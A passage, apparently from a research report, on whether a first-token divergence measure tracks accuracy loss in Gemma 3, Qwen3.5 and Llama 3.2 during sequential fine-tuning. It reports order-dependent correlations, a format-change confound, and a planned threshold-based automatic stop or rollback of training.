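| Gemma 3 | 3.02 / 52.2% | 3.68 / 43.8% | 8.02 / 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.47 / 52.4% | 0.37 / 61.0% | 3.27 / 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.49 / 53.7% | 0.66 / 57.8% | 3.80 / 48.5% |

The divergence correctly identified Gemma as the least stable model from the first task onwards, when its accuracy was still close to that of the others. It was less informative about Qwen and Llama. Both diverged sharply during the arithmetic training, but Qwen lost only 1.9 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 9.3.

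The correlation between divergence and accuracy also depended on the order of the tasks. Across the three models, it was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 when the researchers reversed it. Each correlation is based on nine results, and the second is not statistically significant. Paula and colleagues therefore treat the divergence as a description of change, not a reliable predictor of accuracy.

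The measure covers only the first token after each prompt. The arithmetic training taught the models to answer with a bare number, so a model that used to begin with a word could show a large divergence just because its answer format had changed.

Paula and colleagues plan to have a program stop training or restore an earlier version of the model when the divergence passes a threshold. Their results suggest that each model would need its own threshold, set by comparing past divergences with measured losses. The threshold would also have to allow for intended changes, or the program would undo useful learning along with the damage.
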